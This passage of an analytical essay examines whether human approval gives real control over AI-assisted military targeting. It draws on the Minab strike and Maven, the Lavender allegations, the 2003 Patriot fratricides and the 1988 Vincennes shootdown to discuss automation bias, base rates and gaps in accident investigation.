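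At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was expert opinion, not a measurement of how approvals work, but Minab gives it some support. A person can approve a target in good faith while wrongly assuming that the software has checked it.

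A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion that same week. It found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of indiscriminate attack. The finding isn't binding, and the White House dismissed the council the mission reports to.

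The Pentagon's own report could answer some of the questions about Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the midterms at the earliest, though they had not settled the timing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike.

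### What the inspector general found

In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported on how the Pentagon had carried out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. The review did not investigate Minab, but it shows how poorly equipped the department is to trace errors of this kind. The Army had been building a data platform, due for first use on 1 October 2025, to store reports of civilian harm in a standard format. It stopped the funding after finishing three of five preliminary releases. It also stopped paying for instructors in red teaming, in which independent staff challenge a plan and look for mistakes such as a misidentified target.

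On the day the report came out, the commander of the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate accounts of strikes on schools and hospitals (The Intercept, 2026). The abandoned platform was the kind of database that could have helped corroborate them.

The platform would have been used after a strike, so it would not have corrected the entry for Minab beforehand. It would have helped staff find patterns across incidents. Suppose it held 40 incidents and 12 of them began with an outdated database entry. Staff would have good reason to recheck every other entry of the same age. If each investigation stayed in its own secret file, all 12 could look like isolated mistakes.

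The 2022 plan also directed the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across intelligence and operations doctrine. The inspector general concluded that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff asked for that conclusion to be removed. Errors are harder to trace without a common standard. An intelligence analyst who follows ICD 203 may call a building a "likely" headquarters when the probability is only 60%, but a targeting officer may read "likely" as near certainty. A log would record the word but not how the officer interpreted it.

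The inspector general reported that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security reads the report as showing that the Pentagon is already violating both the policy and the law.

### Lavender's scores and 20-second approvals

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli program that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine reported them in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

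The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to independently verify that each target was lawful.

If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check only confirmed that the target was male. Most people whom the system wrongly marked as militants would have been men, so the check would have caught almost none of Lavender's mistakes, however carefully an officer made it.

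In a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, sources said that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. The targets came from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes sites such as tunnels and rocket positions. The vetting times don't necessarily contradict the 20-second figure, which may describe one officer's work during one period. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. Two of the Post's sources said the army reduced this to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any corroboration.

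The Post's sources also said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing address or phone number. War forces many civilians to change both often. An analyst who saw only a high score could not take that into account, but one who saw "three addresses in two months" could ask whether the person's neighbourhood had been under bombardment.

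Analysts could see the information behind a prediction by double-clicking on it, but how often they did so is unknown. In the Recommender experiments, students who had no queue of targets waiting opened an optional explanation on about four missions in ten. Senior commanders had less information, because their reports did not distinguish between targets that came from algorithms and those that came from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. The Israeli personnel in Shandler and colleagues' survey were more wary of targets from AI, but a commander who doesn't know where a target came from can't apply that extra caution.

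The army told the Post that an officer must approve every recommendation and that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. It does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check these claims. The critics' 10% error rate is equally hard to verify. The critics' accounts show that checking varied a great deal, but not how often it failed.

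### Patriot batteries in 2003

More is publicly known about older accidents. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and limited contact with other units. Their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but included little on how to spot a false alarm. In the Navy jet's case, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

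The crews saw how the system classified each object but had little information with which to question the classification. With the Tornado, a short reason such as "classified by speed and angle of descent; no identification signal" might have helped. It would have shown the crew that the evidence could also fit a friendly jet with a broken transmitter. With the Navy jet, the track itself was false, so an explanation of the classification would have convincingly described a missile. Comparing the track with data from another radar would have been a better check.

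A Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while there were only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong much of the time when it reports a missile. If it recognised all nine missiles but mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 5,000, it would produce about eight false alarms alongside the nine correct alerts, so a "missile" label would be right only about half the time. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the system misidentifies only 0.02% of aircraft, but a crew facing a missile alert needs to know how often such alerts are correct.

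### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and radio warnings to the airliner had gone unanswered. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian identification code. The Navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

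Whereas the crews of the Patriot batteries trusted false information, the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct information that was in the ship's computer but hard to see. The large displays in the command centre did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to read its altitude from a smaller screen and compare successive readings in the few minutes before the captain had to decide. After the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into a way to show on the large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

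The report of a military identification code probably had a different cause. An operator appears to have left his equipment pointed at the airliner's departure airport and picked up the signal of a military aircraft there. A record of where the signal came from would have exposed the mistake. Later analysts have suggested a similar mix-up over altitude. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to another aircraft, which was descending. If the crew asked about the old number, they could have received correct altitude data for that other aircraft. In that case, it is too simple to say that they disregarded correct data.

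### The errors nobody investigates

These cases involved problems that the laboratory tasks left out. The Recommender's students could find every error by comparing the display with a map. At Minab, the contradicting evidence was in a separate computer system, and at least some of the staff thought the software was looking for problems for them. Few researchers would have thought to include that fault in an experiment, because they can only design tests around faults they can imagine.

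But the cases can't show how often operators fail. No one can rerun the first day of the Iran war with the same staff and no Maven, or with a Maven that displayed dates clearly, and the outdated entry might have got through either way. Anonymous officials may also emphasise the software to draw attention away from their own decisions, and Palantir has a commercial reason to emphasise the data.

Accident reports also leave out the errors that operators caught. Suppose a targeting team approves five wrong targets in a month. If it also rejects five wrong targets, it has caught 50% of the errors, and if it rejects 95, it has caught 95%. The public would learn of the same five strikes in both cases. Wrongly rejected recommendations are even less likely to be discovered, because investigators have nothing to examine when nobody attacks a lawful target.
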